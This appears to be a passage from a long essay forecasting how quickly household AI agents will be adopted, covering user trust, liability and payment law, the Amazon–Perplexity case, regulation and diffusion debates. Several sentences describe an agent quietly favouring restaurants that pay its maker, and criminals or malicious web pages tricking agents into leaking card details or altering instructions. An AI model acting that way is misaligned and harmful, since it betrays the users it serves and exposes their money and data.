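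People can be more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they have a little control over its output. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people to predict students' scores on a maths test, and told them that the available model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When people could not change the model's forecasts, 32% chose to use it. That rose to 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73% when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts. Those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles moved it by less than 5 on average. In a later study, the size of the permitted adjustment did not affect how many people chose the model.

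The formula would predict that more people accept a model when they have more control over it, because a tiny adjustment barely reduces the loss from a bad forecast. People seem to value having some say for its own sake, which makes an approval button more attractive than its record of catching errors alone would justify. However, this evidence comes from forecasting games played for a few dollars, in which the models gave estimates but took no action.

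### What users do as they gain experience

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, loosen control gradually, according to usage records in the company's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). By default, the agent asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch to full automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of them, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%.

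Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns (the stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic suggests that they had switched from approving every step to watching and intervening when something went wrong. Users most often interrupted to supply missing information or a correction.

The rise in automatic approval overstates how much any one person's trust grows, because people who lost patience with the agent early never reached 750 sessions. Some users may also have turned on automatic approval only because they found the setting. Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it benefits from evidence that trust grows. Even so, most sessions by the most experienced users still involved some manual approval.

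Someone who gives a household agent two errands a week would need about six months to reach 50 sessions and seven years to reach 750. If trust depends on how many times people have used an agent, it will grow much more slowly at home than among programmers, who may start several sessions a day. A household agent that works in the background every day could build trust faster.

Programmers can also usually undo a bad change to their code. Anthropic separately examined about a million actions by agents that its customers had built on its models, nearly half of them in software engineering. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Claude classified the actions, with only partial checks against other data, but the results fit the formula's prediction that people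 first delegate work whose mistakes are easy to fix.

Anthropic also found that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in about three months. The growth stayed smooth when new models came out, which suggests that users' habits were changing as well as the models' ability. The company concludes that its models can handle more independence than people give them. That may be true of coding, but users may be right to limit that independence on costly or irreversible tasks.

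### Does stated reluctance predict conduct?

Survey answers seem to be better at predicting which tasks people will delegate first than how many people will delegate them. People say they are warier of delegating payments than routine tasks, and, consistent with this, few requests to Perplexity's Comet browser involved buying anything.

The totals are much less reliable. In Channel V Media's survey, 40% of adults would hand over at least one task, five times the share who said they used agents. But EY's *AI could increasingly take over decision‑making from humans* (2026) reports that 16% of more than 18,000 people surveyed worldwide had already used systems that acted for them without human intervention. One in ten users relied on AI to handle purchases, fill shopping carts or do routine banking. About the same share told Accenture they would accept purchases without approval. EY advises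 companies on adopting AI, and its figure may include simple automatic reordering, so it probably overstates how many people have given an agent real discretion.

Public reluctance can also matter less than it seems to. Waymo's rides grew quickly while most Americans were still afraid of self-driving cars, because a service can grow for years before it needs customers who are afraid.

Experience probably explains much of the gap between what people say and what they do. Webster (2026), in *Who Really Wants an AI Personal Assistant?*, reports that people hand over control one step at a time and that experience with AI predicts who is ready first. In Accenture's survey, 31% said that trying cheap, low-risk purchases would make them more comfortable with an agent that buys on its own. People who have never used an agent are guessing how they would feel about one. They might accept far more after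 six months without an error, or stop using it after it books one wrong flight. A survey that followed the same people from their first answers to their later use would be much more informative than any of these surveys.

### Whose side is the agent on?

An agent can complete every task correctly and still serve somebody else's interests. Paul Krugman overlooked this in his version of the Varian Rule. He argued that lack of privacy is already part of being rich, since chauffeurs, maids and doormen know everything but are paid to keep quiet, and he expected digital servants to be similar.

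Stanley (2015), in *Why Paul Krugman Is Wrong About Wearables*, replied that wealthy people have power over their servants. He argued that privacy depends on whether the people who know your secrets can use them against you. An employer can dismiss an indiscreet maid, and loyal staff can help keep other people out. Customers have no such power over the company that runs their software. The company also stores every detail for years, and the government may be able to demand the records. Stanley conceded that people have often chosen convenience over privacy and that Krugman might be right about how widely wearables would spread.

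The same argument applies to money. Suppose an agent makes restaurant bookings without error but favours restaurants that pay its maker, and the average meal is $3 worse value as a result. The $5 benefit shrinks to $2, and the threshold for a booking rises from 80% to 91%. The user may never notice, because a booking at a slightly worse restaurant still looks like a success. Experience is therefore better at teaching people how often an agent fails than whether it puts its maker's interests ahead of theirs.

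Employers had trouble judging loyalty too. Early motorists could dismiss a chauffeur who took commissions from garages, but only if they knew about it. Agent users can also switch to a competitor, although they would probably lose the preferences and history the old agent had learned.

Wright and colleagues found that trust in an agent's recommendations mattered at every level of delegation, but its perceived impartiality became a key requirement only when people considered letting it buy without approval. Doubts about impartiality may therefore do little to stop people from trying an agent, but much more to stop them from letting it buy on its own.

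### Knowing what to hand over

The essayist Gwern argues in *Useful Outsourcing Is Hard* that people who have never had staff may not know what to do with an assistant, however reliable and loyal it is. Gwern suggests that anyone who struggles to find uses for AI ask whether a human working for free would be any help. If not, a smarter machine won't solve the problem. Some companies that supply remote assistants make new clients fill in forms and take a short course on using an assistant before assigning them one.

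Gwern is a heavy user of AI but could not find a way to spend more than about $50 a month on it. The AI lacked the notes, habits and half-formed ideas behind each essay, and explaining them took longer than writing the essay. Gwern, who had a middle-class upbringing, describes a similar problem at luxury hotels, with no whims for the staff to satisfy. Few people today have had a secretary, so most would have to learn to delegate from scratch. The Varian Rule does not account for this delay, because people can use a television without learning to delegate.

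The essay dates from the time of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and newer agents remove some of the obstacles it describes. They can remember past conversations and read email and calendars, so users have less to explain, but users still have to decide what is worth asking for.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzes about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. A typical instruction from a novice led to about five actions by the agent, compared with 12 for an expert. Novices reached a verified success in 15% of sessions, against 28% to 33% for people with at least intermediate knowledge. When a session ran into trouble, novices abandoned it without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

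Expertise here means knowledge of the task itself. An accountant who can't program counts as an expert if they know exactly which rules the program must follow. This is encouraging for household agents, since most people are experts on their own kitchens, children and travel habits. Most of the gain also came between novice and intermediate, so modest practice may be enough.

There is weaker evidence that skill at delegating also helps. When the work involved producing code, managers had the highest rate of verified success of any large occupational group, slightly above software engineers. Anthropic suggests that experience directing people may carry over to directing an agent. But managers may also be more likely to tell the agent when it has done what they wanted, which counts towards a verified success.

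Agents can also find some of their own work. The Dot that offers to claim a price-match refund, for example, needs only its owner's approval. This suits people who have never had an assistant, but it also gives the company more influence over which errands they think of.

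## How much can law and gatekeepers slow agents down?

Laws can slow a technology before or after launch. Under *permission before launch*, a company must satisfy a regulator before it sells anything, as Waymo must in California before it charges for rides. Under *liability afterwards*, a company can launch when it likes but answers to a court or regulator for any harm it causes. Liability rarely keeps a product off the market, but it affects how many people use the product because it determines who pays for mistakes, and that cost helps set the trust threshold.

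In the United States, the only legal check on most consumer agents is liability for harm. Meta and OpenAI needed no licence to let Muse and Dots shop or send email for their users.

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and document "high-risk" AI systems before selling them, though for most of these systems the company does the assessment itself. The high-risk list includes hiring, marking exams and credit scoring, but does not mention booking tables or ordering groceries, so an ordinary errand agent mainly has to tell the people it deals with that it is an AI. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The delay helps companies that sell hiring software much more than those that sell household agents.

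European payment law is a bigger obstacle. When someone pays online, the bank must usually ask for two proofs of identity, such as a phone and a fingerprint, and tie the approval to a particular amount and payee. This makes it hard for a user to approve a purchase today if an agent will choose the shop and price next week. There are exemptions, including one for payments under €30, and companies are looking for ways to comply. In March 2026 Mastercard and the bank Santander completed what they called Europe's first live payment by an AI agent within a regulated banking framework, according to The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments*. For now, the rule limits most European agents to choosing purchases that the user then approves, and few people say they want agents to go further.

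### Who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing?

In the United States, who bears the loss from a stolen card depends on the type of card. Debit cards fall under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, which implements it. If a thief uses a stolen debit card, the owner loses at most $50 if they tell the bank within two business days of learning of the theft, and at most $500 if they tell it within 60 days of the bank statement (Benton, 2025, *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*). Card networks usually promise to cover the rest.

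These limits apply only to payments the owner did not authorise. If an owner lends a card to a relative or co-worker who then spends more than agreed, the owner is "fully liable" until they tell the bank that person may no longer use the card, according to the official commentary in CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*. A law firm's guide, Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), applies the same rule to AI agents.

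The wording of Regulation E seems to leave debit card users with the loss when an agent makes a payment they didn't want. A payment is unauthorised only if a "person" other than the consumer makes it, and "person" includes companies but not software. If the law treats the agent as its maker acting for the user, the user gave that company the card and bears the loss. If the law treats the agent as only a tool, the user made the payment. However, Lande (2026) warned in *New Reg E Liability* that AI shopping could dramatically increase what banks owe under the regulation. For instance, banks might have to pay if a criminal tricked an agent into giving up its owner's card details, because the regulation counts payments by someone who got the card through fraud as unauthorised.

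Credit cards protect buyers better. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), buyers' liability for unauthorised purchases is usually limited to $50. Buyers can also dispute charges for goods they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed, and Goodwin notes that the shop usually bears the loss.

Whether users can recover the loss from a wrong purchase can determine whether an agent is worth using. Suppose an agent saves its user $10 worth of time on each correct purchase, and each wrong purchase costs $300. If the user bears the whole loss, the agent must be right 97% of the time to break even (300 / 310). If a credit card dispute reduces the loss to $20 worth of trouble, 67% is enough (20 / 30). EU shoppers get similar protection from their right to return most goods bought online within 14 days, but that right does not cover hotel and flight bookings, which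 are among the tasks people most often imagine giving to an agent.

None of these rules settles a dispute between the user and the company that makes the agent. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight exactly as instructed, but with one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The user never mentioned connection times. A court would have to decide whether the instructions implied a trip that a traveller could complete. A company can protect itself by having users read each shop's terms before every purchase, but users then lose much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

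Agent makers are also subject to consumer protection law, which lets the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) act against unfair or deceptive business practices without any new law on AI. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Anthropic said the probe could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models. But the probe has not stopped OpenAI from launching Dots after it began, or from opening them to more subscribers since.

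### Work that needs a licence

Some of the most valuable tasks for an agent belong to professions that the law already restricts. DoNotPay, a start-up that advertised a "robot lawyer", ran into both licensing and liability rules. In 2023 it planned to have an AI argue a traffic case by feeding lines to the defendant through an earpiece, but it dropped the plan after bar officials warned its founder that he could go to jail for practising law without a licence. It kept selling its ordinary service, which drafted letters and legal forms. The FTC later ordered the company to pay $193,000 for claiming that this service could match a human lawyer. Licensing stopped the courtroom agent before its first hearing, while liability led to a modest payment years after the drafting service went on sale.

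American states regulate medical work separately. Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025, but in January 2026 Utah began a trial in which software from the company Doctronic renews some prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. In finance, a robo-adviser must register as an investment adviser before it starts, and can then serve the whole country.

Chatbots answer legal and medical questions every day without a licence. The law is strictest when software takes the professional's place by representing a client or prescribing a drug. Licensing therefore restricts agents more than it restricted chatbots, which is another reason to be careful about using the spread of chatbots to forecast the spread of agents.

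### When a government withdraws the model

An agent depends on its underlying model, and the US government has shown that it can make a model unavailable. An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary framework that gives the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Under the order's terms, companies do not need a licence. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what American companies supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that, in practice, companies now need permission.

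Even so, the delays are short. A company that waited the full 30 days and then lost its model for as long as Anthropic did would be 49 days behind. That is about 2% of the 6.6 years the average product on the Bass curve takes to reach half its market.

The effect is probably even smaller for household errands, because they rarely need the newest model. On OpenAI's test of everyday tasks, GPT-5.6 scored as well as the newer GPT-6 Astra. If a government had held Astra back, people could have kept using agents built on the older model. Delays matter more for tasks that current agents do too unreliably, such as buying a car, because those tasks need better models. An indefinite refusal could cause a delay of years, and the three weeks in June don't help predict its effect.

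A sudden withdrawal also does harm that a short delay does not, because every agent that relies on the model has to switch to another one or stop on the same day. Someone who had let such an agent handle their bills might hesitate to do it again.

### Amazon against Perplexity

Private companies can also refuse to deal with agents. Amazon told Perplexity, the maker of the Comet browser, that Perplexity's AI products could not use the Amazon store. Perplexity went ahead anyway and declined to have its agent identify itself, a step that would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025, complaining that agents degraded the shopping experience. Perplexity said Amazon was suppressing a competitor that threatened its advertising.

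On 9 March 2026 a federal judge sided with Amazon, barring Perplexity from using agents to access Amazon's systems and ordering it to destroy the Amazon data the agents had collected (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026). An appeals court suspended the order about a week later (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

The appeals court overturned the order on 4 August. Its reasoning depends on how Comet works. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that when a user asks for a product, the agent sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Only the user's own browser contacts Amazon. The main US anti-hacking law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without permission, and the court held that "whoever" means a person. It treated the agent as a tool, so the person visiting Amazon is the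 user, who is allowed to do so. The judges added that a broader reading could make people criminals simply for using an AI browser.

The appeals court refused to reconsider on 10 September. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes the court's view that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". By then, ten months after Amazon sued, the law had kept Comet out of Amazon's store for about a week at most.

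Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, concludes that no statute now lets retailers bar agents. That holds for agents that run on a shopper's own machine, but it may not hold for others, such as OpenAI's Dots, which run in the cloud and connect to shops from outside the user's home. Ropes & Gray thinks a system that contacts a shop's servers directly could get a different ruling, and the court said it was not creating "a new legal regime" for agents.

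Amazon can also still enforce its terms of service, and an earlier case suggests that this could be enough. In 2022 the same appeals court sided with hiQ, which collected public LinkedIn profiles, on the anti-hacking law, but later that year a lower court found that hiQ had broken its contract with LinkedIn. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban.

A shop can also block agents by technical means, without going to court. Amazon blocked Meta's Muse this autumn, after the appeals court ruled for Perplexity. Amazon has unusually good reasons to do this, since it sells advertising aimed at shoppers and has its own shopping assistant. A smaller shop that blocked agents would mostly lose customers to Amazon.

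### The card companies' standards

Shops that want to admit agents have to tell them apart from malicious bots, and Visa (2025) introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol for this purpose. Visa's rules now require companies offering agent payments to register with the network, verify each user's instructions, set spending controls to match, and keep records. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* describes a similar record linking the cardholder, the instructions and the purchase, so that everyone has the same evidence in a dispute. Google's Agent Payments Protocol has the user sign the agent's instructions cryptographically, which makes it harder for a malicious web page to change them, according to FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*.

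Goodwin thinks the card networks' rules are partly meant to slow adoption. But some of those rules should speed it up. American Express has promised to cover mistaken purchases by agents registered on its network, which gives its customers better protection than Regulation E gives debit card users. The documentation for Google's AP2 protocol says that uncertainty over who is responsible for errors will make users reluctant to hand over their money.

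Clear rules may have helped an earlier payment technology spread. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), by the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks, credits the 1978 act with giving Americans the confidence to move from cash and cheques to electronic payments. The act cannot have been the only reason, because debit cards did not become common until the 1990s. The association also warns that agents looking for the lowest fee might use newer payment systems, such as those based on cryptocurrency, that lack the card networks' protections.

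Competing standards are a smaller obstacle. In *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026), PYMNTS expects no single protocol to win, so shops will probably have to support several, much as they accept several brands of card. Sataua (2026) points out in *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* that the card companies are racing to build these systems while many shoppers are still unwilling to let an agent pay.

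### How long earlier rules held technologies back

Requiring permission before launch has caused the longest delays. Bell Labs engineers described the idea of a cellular phone network in 1947, but the first commercial one in the United States opened only in 1983, four years after Japan's. Developing the electronics took much of that time, but American regulators also took more than a decade to decide who could use the radio frequencies, so waiting for permission probably added several years. The Varian Rule leaves out this kind of delay because its forecast starts when rich people already have the product.

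Rules that arrive after a launch have done less to slow adoption. San Francisco and California officials ordered Uber to stop a few months after it opened in 2010. Uber kept operating, and in 2013 California wrote new rules that allowed ride-hailing. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that Uber was a transport service, which let countries demand taxi-style licences, but by then millions of Europeans had used it.

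The closest precedent for Amazon's dispute with Perplexity involves budgeting apps that logged into customers' bank accounts for them. In late 2015 several large American banks restricted the apps' access. JPMorgan's block ended just over a year later, when the bank agreed to give Intuit, the owner of the budgeting app Mint, a formal connection to its customers' data.

| Task | Main restriction on an agent in the United States | Likely delay |
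|---|---|---|
| Booking a table, drafting email | Liability afterwards | Little |
| Buying from small shops | Card network rules | Months |
| Buying from Amazon | Amazon's consent, or more court rulings | A year or more |
| Managing investments | Registration as an adviser | Months |
| Prescribing drugs, representing a client in court | State licence | Years, state by state |

The delays in the table are rough judgements from these few cases. Most household errands are in the top rows, where the law mainly affects how much a mistake costs the user. Amazon is the exception because so much American online shopping goes through it. If it keeps outside agents away, many people's first shopping agent will be Amazon's own.

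## Why might agents break the historical pattern, and why might they not?

Most household errands need no licence, so the law allows agents to spread quickly. Whether they do depends on what slowed earlier technologies. One view is that people and organisations need decades to change their habits, however good the machine is. The other is that earlier machines did only part of a person's job, and that a machine able to do all of it would spread about as fast as companies can hire.

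### Separate clocks for inventing, selling and using

The best-known case for slow spread is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They consider AI a "normal" technology, like electricity and the internet, so they expect it to change the economy a great deal, but over decades.

They divide a technology's progress into steps that happen at different speeds. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, and companies build products with it. People and firms then decide whether to adopt those products, and organisations, laws and habits slowly change to suit them. Methods can improve quickly while the later steps make little progress.

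Progress is slowest where mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human within a few hours by playing against itself, because losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars also improve by driving, collecting data and driving again, but this took more than two decades because safety limited how much engineers could expand each round of testing. A travel-booking agent is much less dangerous than a car, but Narayanan and Kapoor think its mistakes still cost too much for it to learn freely from real bookings. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate with Narayanan, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra divides this delay into two parts. Companies have to wait for an agent to fail in the real world before they can learn from the failure, and people may not want to be test subjects.

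Reorganisation takes even longer. Edison opened his first central power station in New York in the early 1880s. By the turn of the century, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical drive in American factories, and only 3% of homes had electric light, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. Factory owners who switched to electricity gained little at first. The large gains came almost forty years after the station opened, when owners redesigned whole factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers.

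The electric motor is a better guide to firms than to households. Households did not have to reorganise as factories did, and an electric lamp was useful as soon as it was installed. Most American homes still had no electricity until the mid-1920s, largely because the wires had not reached them. The reorganisation that could delay household agents would mostly have to happen outside the home. For example, if a dentist takes bookings only by phone and a school accepts forms only from a parent who has logged in, an agent can do little until they change.

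### What sign-ups leave out

Despite the record-breaking growth of chatbots, Narayanan and Kapoor think AI may have spread more slowly than the PC when measured by how much people use it. They note that 40% of American adults used generative AI in 2024, but that it assisted only an estimated 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Even the later estimate of 1% to 7% is low.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) also criticises the popular chart in which ChatGPT reaches 100 million users in two months. The chart compares ChatGPT with social networks, which are of little use until a user's friends join, and with Spotify, which was invitation-only at first. ChatGPT apparently took about a year to gain its next 100 million users.

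They report that almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. These models work through a problem before answering. They were better at hard questions, and anyone with a subscription could select one from a menu.

OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025 weakens the argument, though. GPT-5 automatically spends more time thinking when a question needs it, and use of thinking models rose dramatically. Users didn't have to learn a new habit because OpenAI had changed the default. Agents could spread in the same way if a chatbot that recommends a restaurant starts offering to book it. Users would still have to connect their accounts and approve payments, but a default can bring in people who would never have looked for an agent.

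The two researchers have not changed their minds as models have improved. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan write that AI capabilities will continue to improve quickly, but that the pace of human and organisational change will hold back their effects. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan says the framework holds unless there is some discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. On this view, a rapid rise in the amount of work people hand over to AI would be evidence against slow spread, but an impressive new model would not.

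### A product that improves while it spreads

The best argument that agents will break the historical pattern is how fast they are improving. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for. The score is the share of projects where judges rate the agent's work at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

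METR measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. It estimates in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that this length doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold a year. The length was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

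Cars and mobile phones also improved as they spread. But someone who bought a car in 1912 kept driving the same car, while a software update reaches every user of an agent within days. Each improvement in agents makes some new task worth handing over, which enlarges the market. The basic Bass model leaves out this growth.

The next table shows how much this could matter. All three columns use the average Bass values, p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, with invented ceilings on the share of households that would want an agent. In the first column, agents never improve and the ceiling stays at 10%. In the second, it starts at 10% and rises by ten percentage points a year. In the third, it is 100% from the start.

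| Years after launch | Ceiling stays at 10% | Ceiling rises ten points a year | Ceiling of 100% from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2% | 2.2% | 12% |
| 5 | 2.7% | 7.0% | 27% |
| 10 | 7.8% | 42% | 78% |

After three years the first two columns differ by only one percentage point, too little for most surveys to detect. By the tenth year, five times as many households have an agent in the second column as in the first. Rapid improvement can therefore be nearly invisible in early adoption figures. The second column is still far behind the third, because people still take time to copy one another.

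The test scores may also overstate how much better agents have become at errands. METR's headline figure is for tasks that a model completes half the time, and most people want more reliability than that before they stop checking. In METR's original 2025 results, the tasks a model could complete 80% of the time were about a fifth as long. If that ratio still holds, the best models can do tasks of about five hours with 80% reliability. Few errands take that long, so task length probably doesn't stop an agent from doing the shopping. More likely obstacles are websites that block the agent and preferences the user hasn't mentioned, and METR's largely software tasks don't test for either.

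People also have to notice that agents have improved. Someone who gave up on an agent after a botched booking in 2026 won't see how good the 2027 version is unless they try again. Many iPhone owners decided years ago that Siri was only good for setting timers, and a better Siri may not be enough to change their minds.

### Can an agent install itself?

A household that wanted electric light needed wires, and one that wanted the internet in 1995 usually had to buy a computer first. Most households already have everything an agent needs to run, which removes one cause of the long wait between launch and takeoff, although Siri had the same advantage.

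Agents could also do some of the setup that earlier technologies left to their owners. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, suggests that a sufficiently flexible AI might adapt itself to a job, whereas firms had to restructure jobs around earlier technologies. Perplexity's Comet already does this in a small way by using a shop's ordinary website, so the shop doesn't have to build anything for it. An agent with access to a family's email could work out which airline they prefer and which child is allergic to nuts, without anyone filling in a form.

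AI companies still rely on people for much of the work of fitting AI into customers' operations. OpenAI's Forward Deployed Engineers do this for companies such as the tractor maker John Deere, and they have also worked directly with farmers on recommendations for applying pesticide. If agents could install themselves, OpenAI would have little reason to send engineers. Households are much simpler than John Deere, but they don't get an engineer's help.

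### Is slow diffusion an excuse for missing ability?

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) calls talk of slow diffusion "cope", a comforting excuse for the fact that AI models can't yet do most jobs. If they could, he argues, companies would find them easier to take on than new employees. An AI could read a company's messages and files in minutes, and a company that had found one good AI worker could start another copy of it instead of risking a new hire. Patel borrows a comparison from the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who points out that skilled, enterprising immigrants fit into the economy without waiting for it to reorganise.

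Patel thinks AI lacks the ability to learn on the job, which is what makes people valuable. He describes a biologist who had to judge whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do this. But every laboratory prepares its slides differently, and nobody will pay to train a model for each small task.

Earlier substitutes for hired people provide a rough test of Patel's claim. If missing ability fully explains slow adoption, the substitutes that worked well should have spread quickly.

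| Substitute | Could it do the job? | How far it spread | Does missing ability explain this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siri and Alexa before 2025 | No | Very widely, but few people gave them errands | Yes |
| Robo-advisers | The investing, but not the reassurance | About 3% of households use one for information | Partly |
| Free portfolio tool in India | Yes, for clients with few shares | The median user ran it once | No |
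| Waymo | Yes, in the areas it serves | Under 1% of American ride-hailing | Partly |
| ChatGPT's thinking models | Yes, for hard questions | Under 1% of users a day, until the default changed | No |

The Indian portfolio tool is the clearest counterexample to Patel's argument, because it was free and worked for the clients who needed it most. Waymo is a mixed case, since permits and preparation slow it down, but its trouble with freeways is a gap in ability.

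Patel could fairly answer that all of these are narrow tools, while his argument is about an AI as adaptable as a person. But his comparison with immigrants is too optimistic. Foreign doctors and lawyers often wait years for a licence, and other immigrants enter a labour market with jobs, managers and payrolls ready for them. Households have nothing similar. Remote human assistants already work for much less than an American secretary earns, yet very few families employ one. These assistants can learn on the job, so the ability to learn isn't enough to create demand for delegation.

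Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disputed the "cope" argument when Patel interviewed him in early 2026. He said that adoption is fast but not infinitely fast, and that a company still has to do a lot of selling (*On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, 2026). Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, and Amodei guessed that this pace would start to level off during 2026. His mention of limits is fairly credible because he had an incentive to describe demand for his product as unlimited.

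Patel expects AI to need another five to ten years to learn on the job as well as people do. Until then, he and Narayanan would both predict that agents will take over household work gradually, though for different reasons. Once AI can learn that well, Patel expects a sudden rush, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same slow adjustment to continue.

### Why firms are ahead of households

Narayanan and Kapoor treat software development as the best test of their argument, because AI is most capable there and faces few regulations. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (2026), they cite a study of 100,000 GitHub developers in which AI agents led to an eightfold increase in lines of code written but only 30% more software releases. They explain the gap by dividing the work into three layers: deciding what to build, building it, and checking and taking responsibility for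 the result. Agents have compressed the building layer and left the other two largely unchanged.

Earlier studies found that developers spend between 9% and 61% of their time coding. If agents cut that time to zero, developers could finish between 1.1 and 2.6 times as much work. The increase would be about 30% if coding had taken up 23% of the job, since 1 / (1 − 0.23) is about 1.3.

The same arithmetic applies to errands. Suppose a parent spends four hours organising a child's birthday party, one of them on ordering the cake, booking the room and sending invitations. An agent that did those three tasks perfectly would save a quarter of the time. The parent would still have to agree on a theme with the child, decide whom to invite and deal with whatever arrives. theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, objects that AI could learn any task a person can do, including managing other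 AIs. That may be true, but many parents would want to choose the theme even if an agent could do it better.

Developers also throw away much of what agents produce, which households can't do with their plane tickets. In SWE-chat, a collection of coding sessions that open-source developers agreed to share, only 44% of the code agents wrote remained in what the developers saved.

Firms also have a stronger reason than households to adopt agents. *Lab vs. Life* raises the possibility that fast adopters will out-compete cautious ones, as Uber did when it disregarded taxi laws. That competition can force a reluctant company to use agents. Households don't face the same pressure, except perhaps in a few cases, such as concert tickets and summer camp places, where families with agents could get in first.

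These differences help to explain why chatbots had their biggest lead over earlier technologies at home, while agents have spread faster at work. People already get a lot from chatbots without reorganising anything. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that by early 2026 generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to American consumers, beyond what they paid for it. That is probably more than $1,000 per user. But the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, writing after several weeks away from work, found it easy not to think about AI at all. His *When will average people feel AI's impact?* (2026) calls AI "a rounding error in everyday life", because most people have no tangible new product to show for it.

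Using agents at work could still speed up their adoption at home. Many people learned to use the internet at the office before they paid for it themselves, and someone who supervises agents at work would not have to learn to delegate from scratch.

### What the expert panels forecast

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert on a panel of 339 from industry, academia and policy expects AI to assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030. If the share of workers using AI stayed at 45%, those workers would have to average 40% of their hours with it to reach that figure. The forecast therefore implies much heavier use than today's. But it covers any help from AI, including a quick question to a chatbot, so it doesn't show how much work the experts expect agents to take over.

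The panel's forecast for robotaxis is easier to check. The median expert expected them to provide about 20% of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, while the median member of the public expected 12%. Waymo now provides a little under 1%. To reach 20% on its own, it would have to double its share about every eleven months. It was growing faster than that until February 2026, but at its pace over the nine months since, it would reach only about 3% by the end of 2030.

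The experts have become more confident that AI will have a large impact. Among those who answered both surveys, the share who thought "technology of the century" was the most likely level of impact rose from 38% to 53% by June 2026, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. About three-quarters of the experts barely changed their individual forecasts, however. The panel's examples of that level, electricity and the car, both took decades to reach most homes, so an expert can agree with Narayanan and Kapoor about speed and still expect AI's effects to be enormous.

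Experts' answers also depend heavily on the wording of the question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes a large 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The 69-year gap is better evidence of the researchers' uncertainty than of how long diffusion takes. Changes of wording alone moved answers by ten to fifteen years, and the median date for full automation had been 2164 in a survey only a year before. The researchers also answered before anyone could buy a general-purpose agent.

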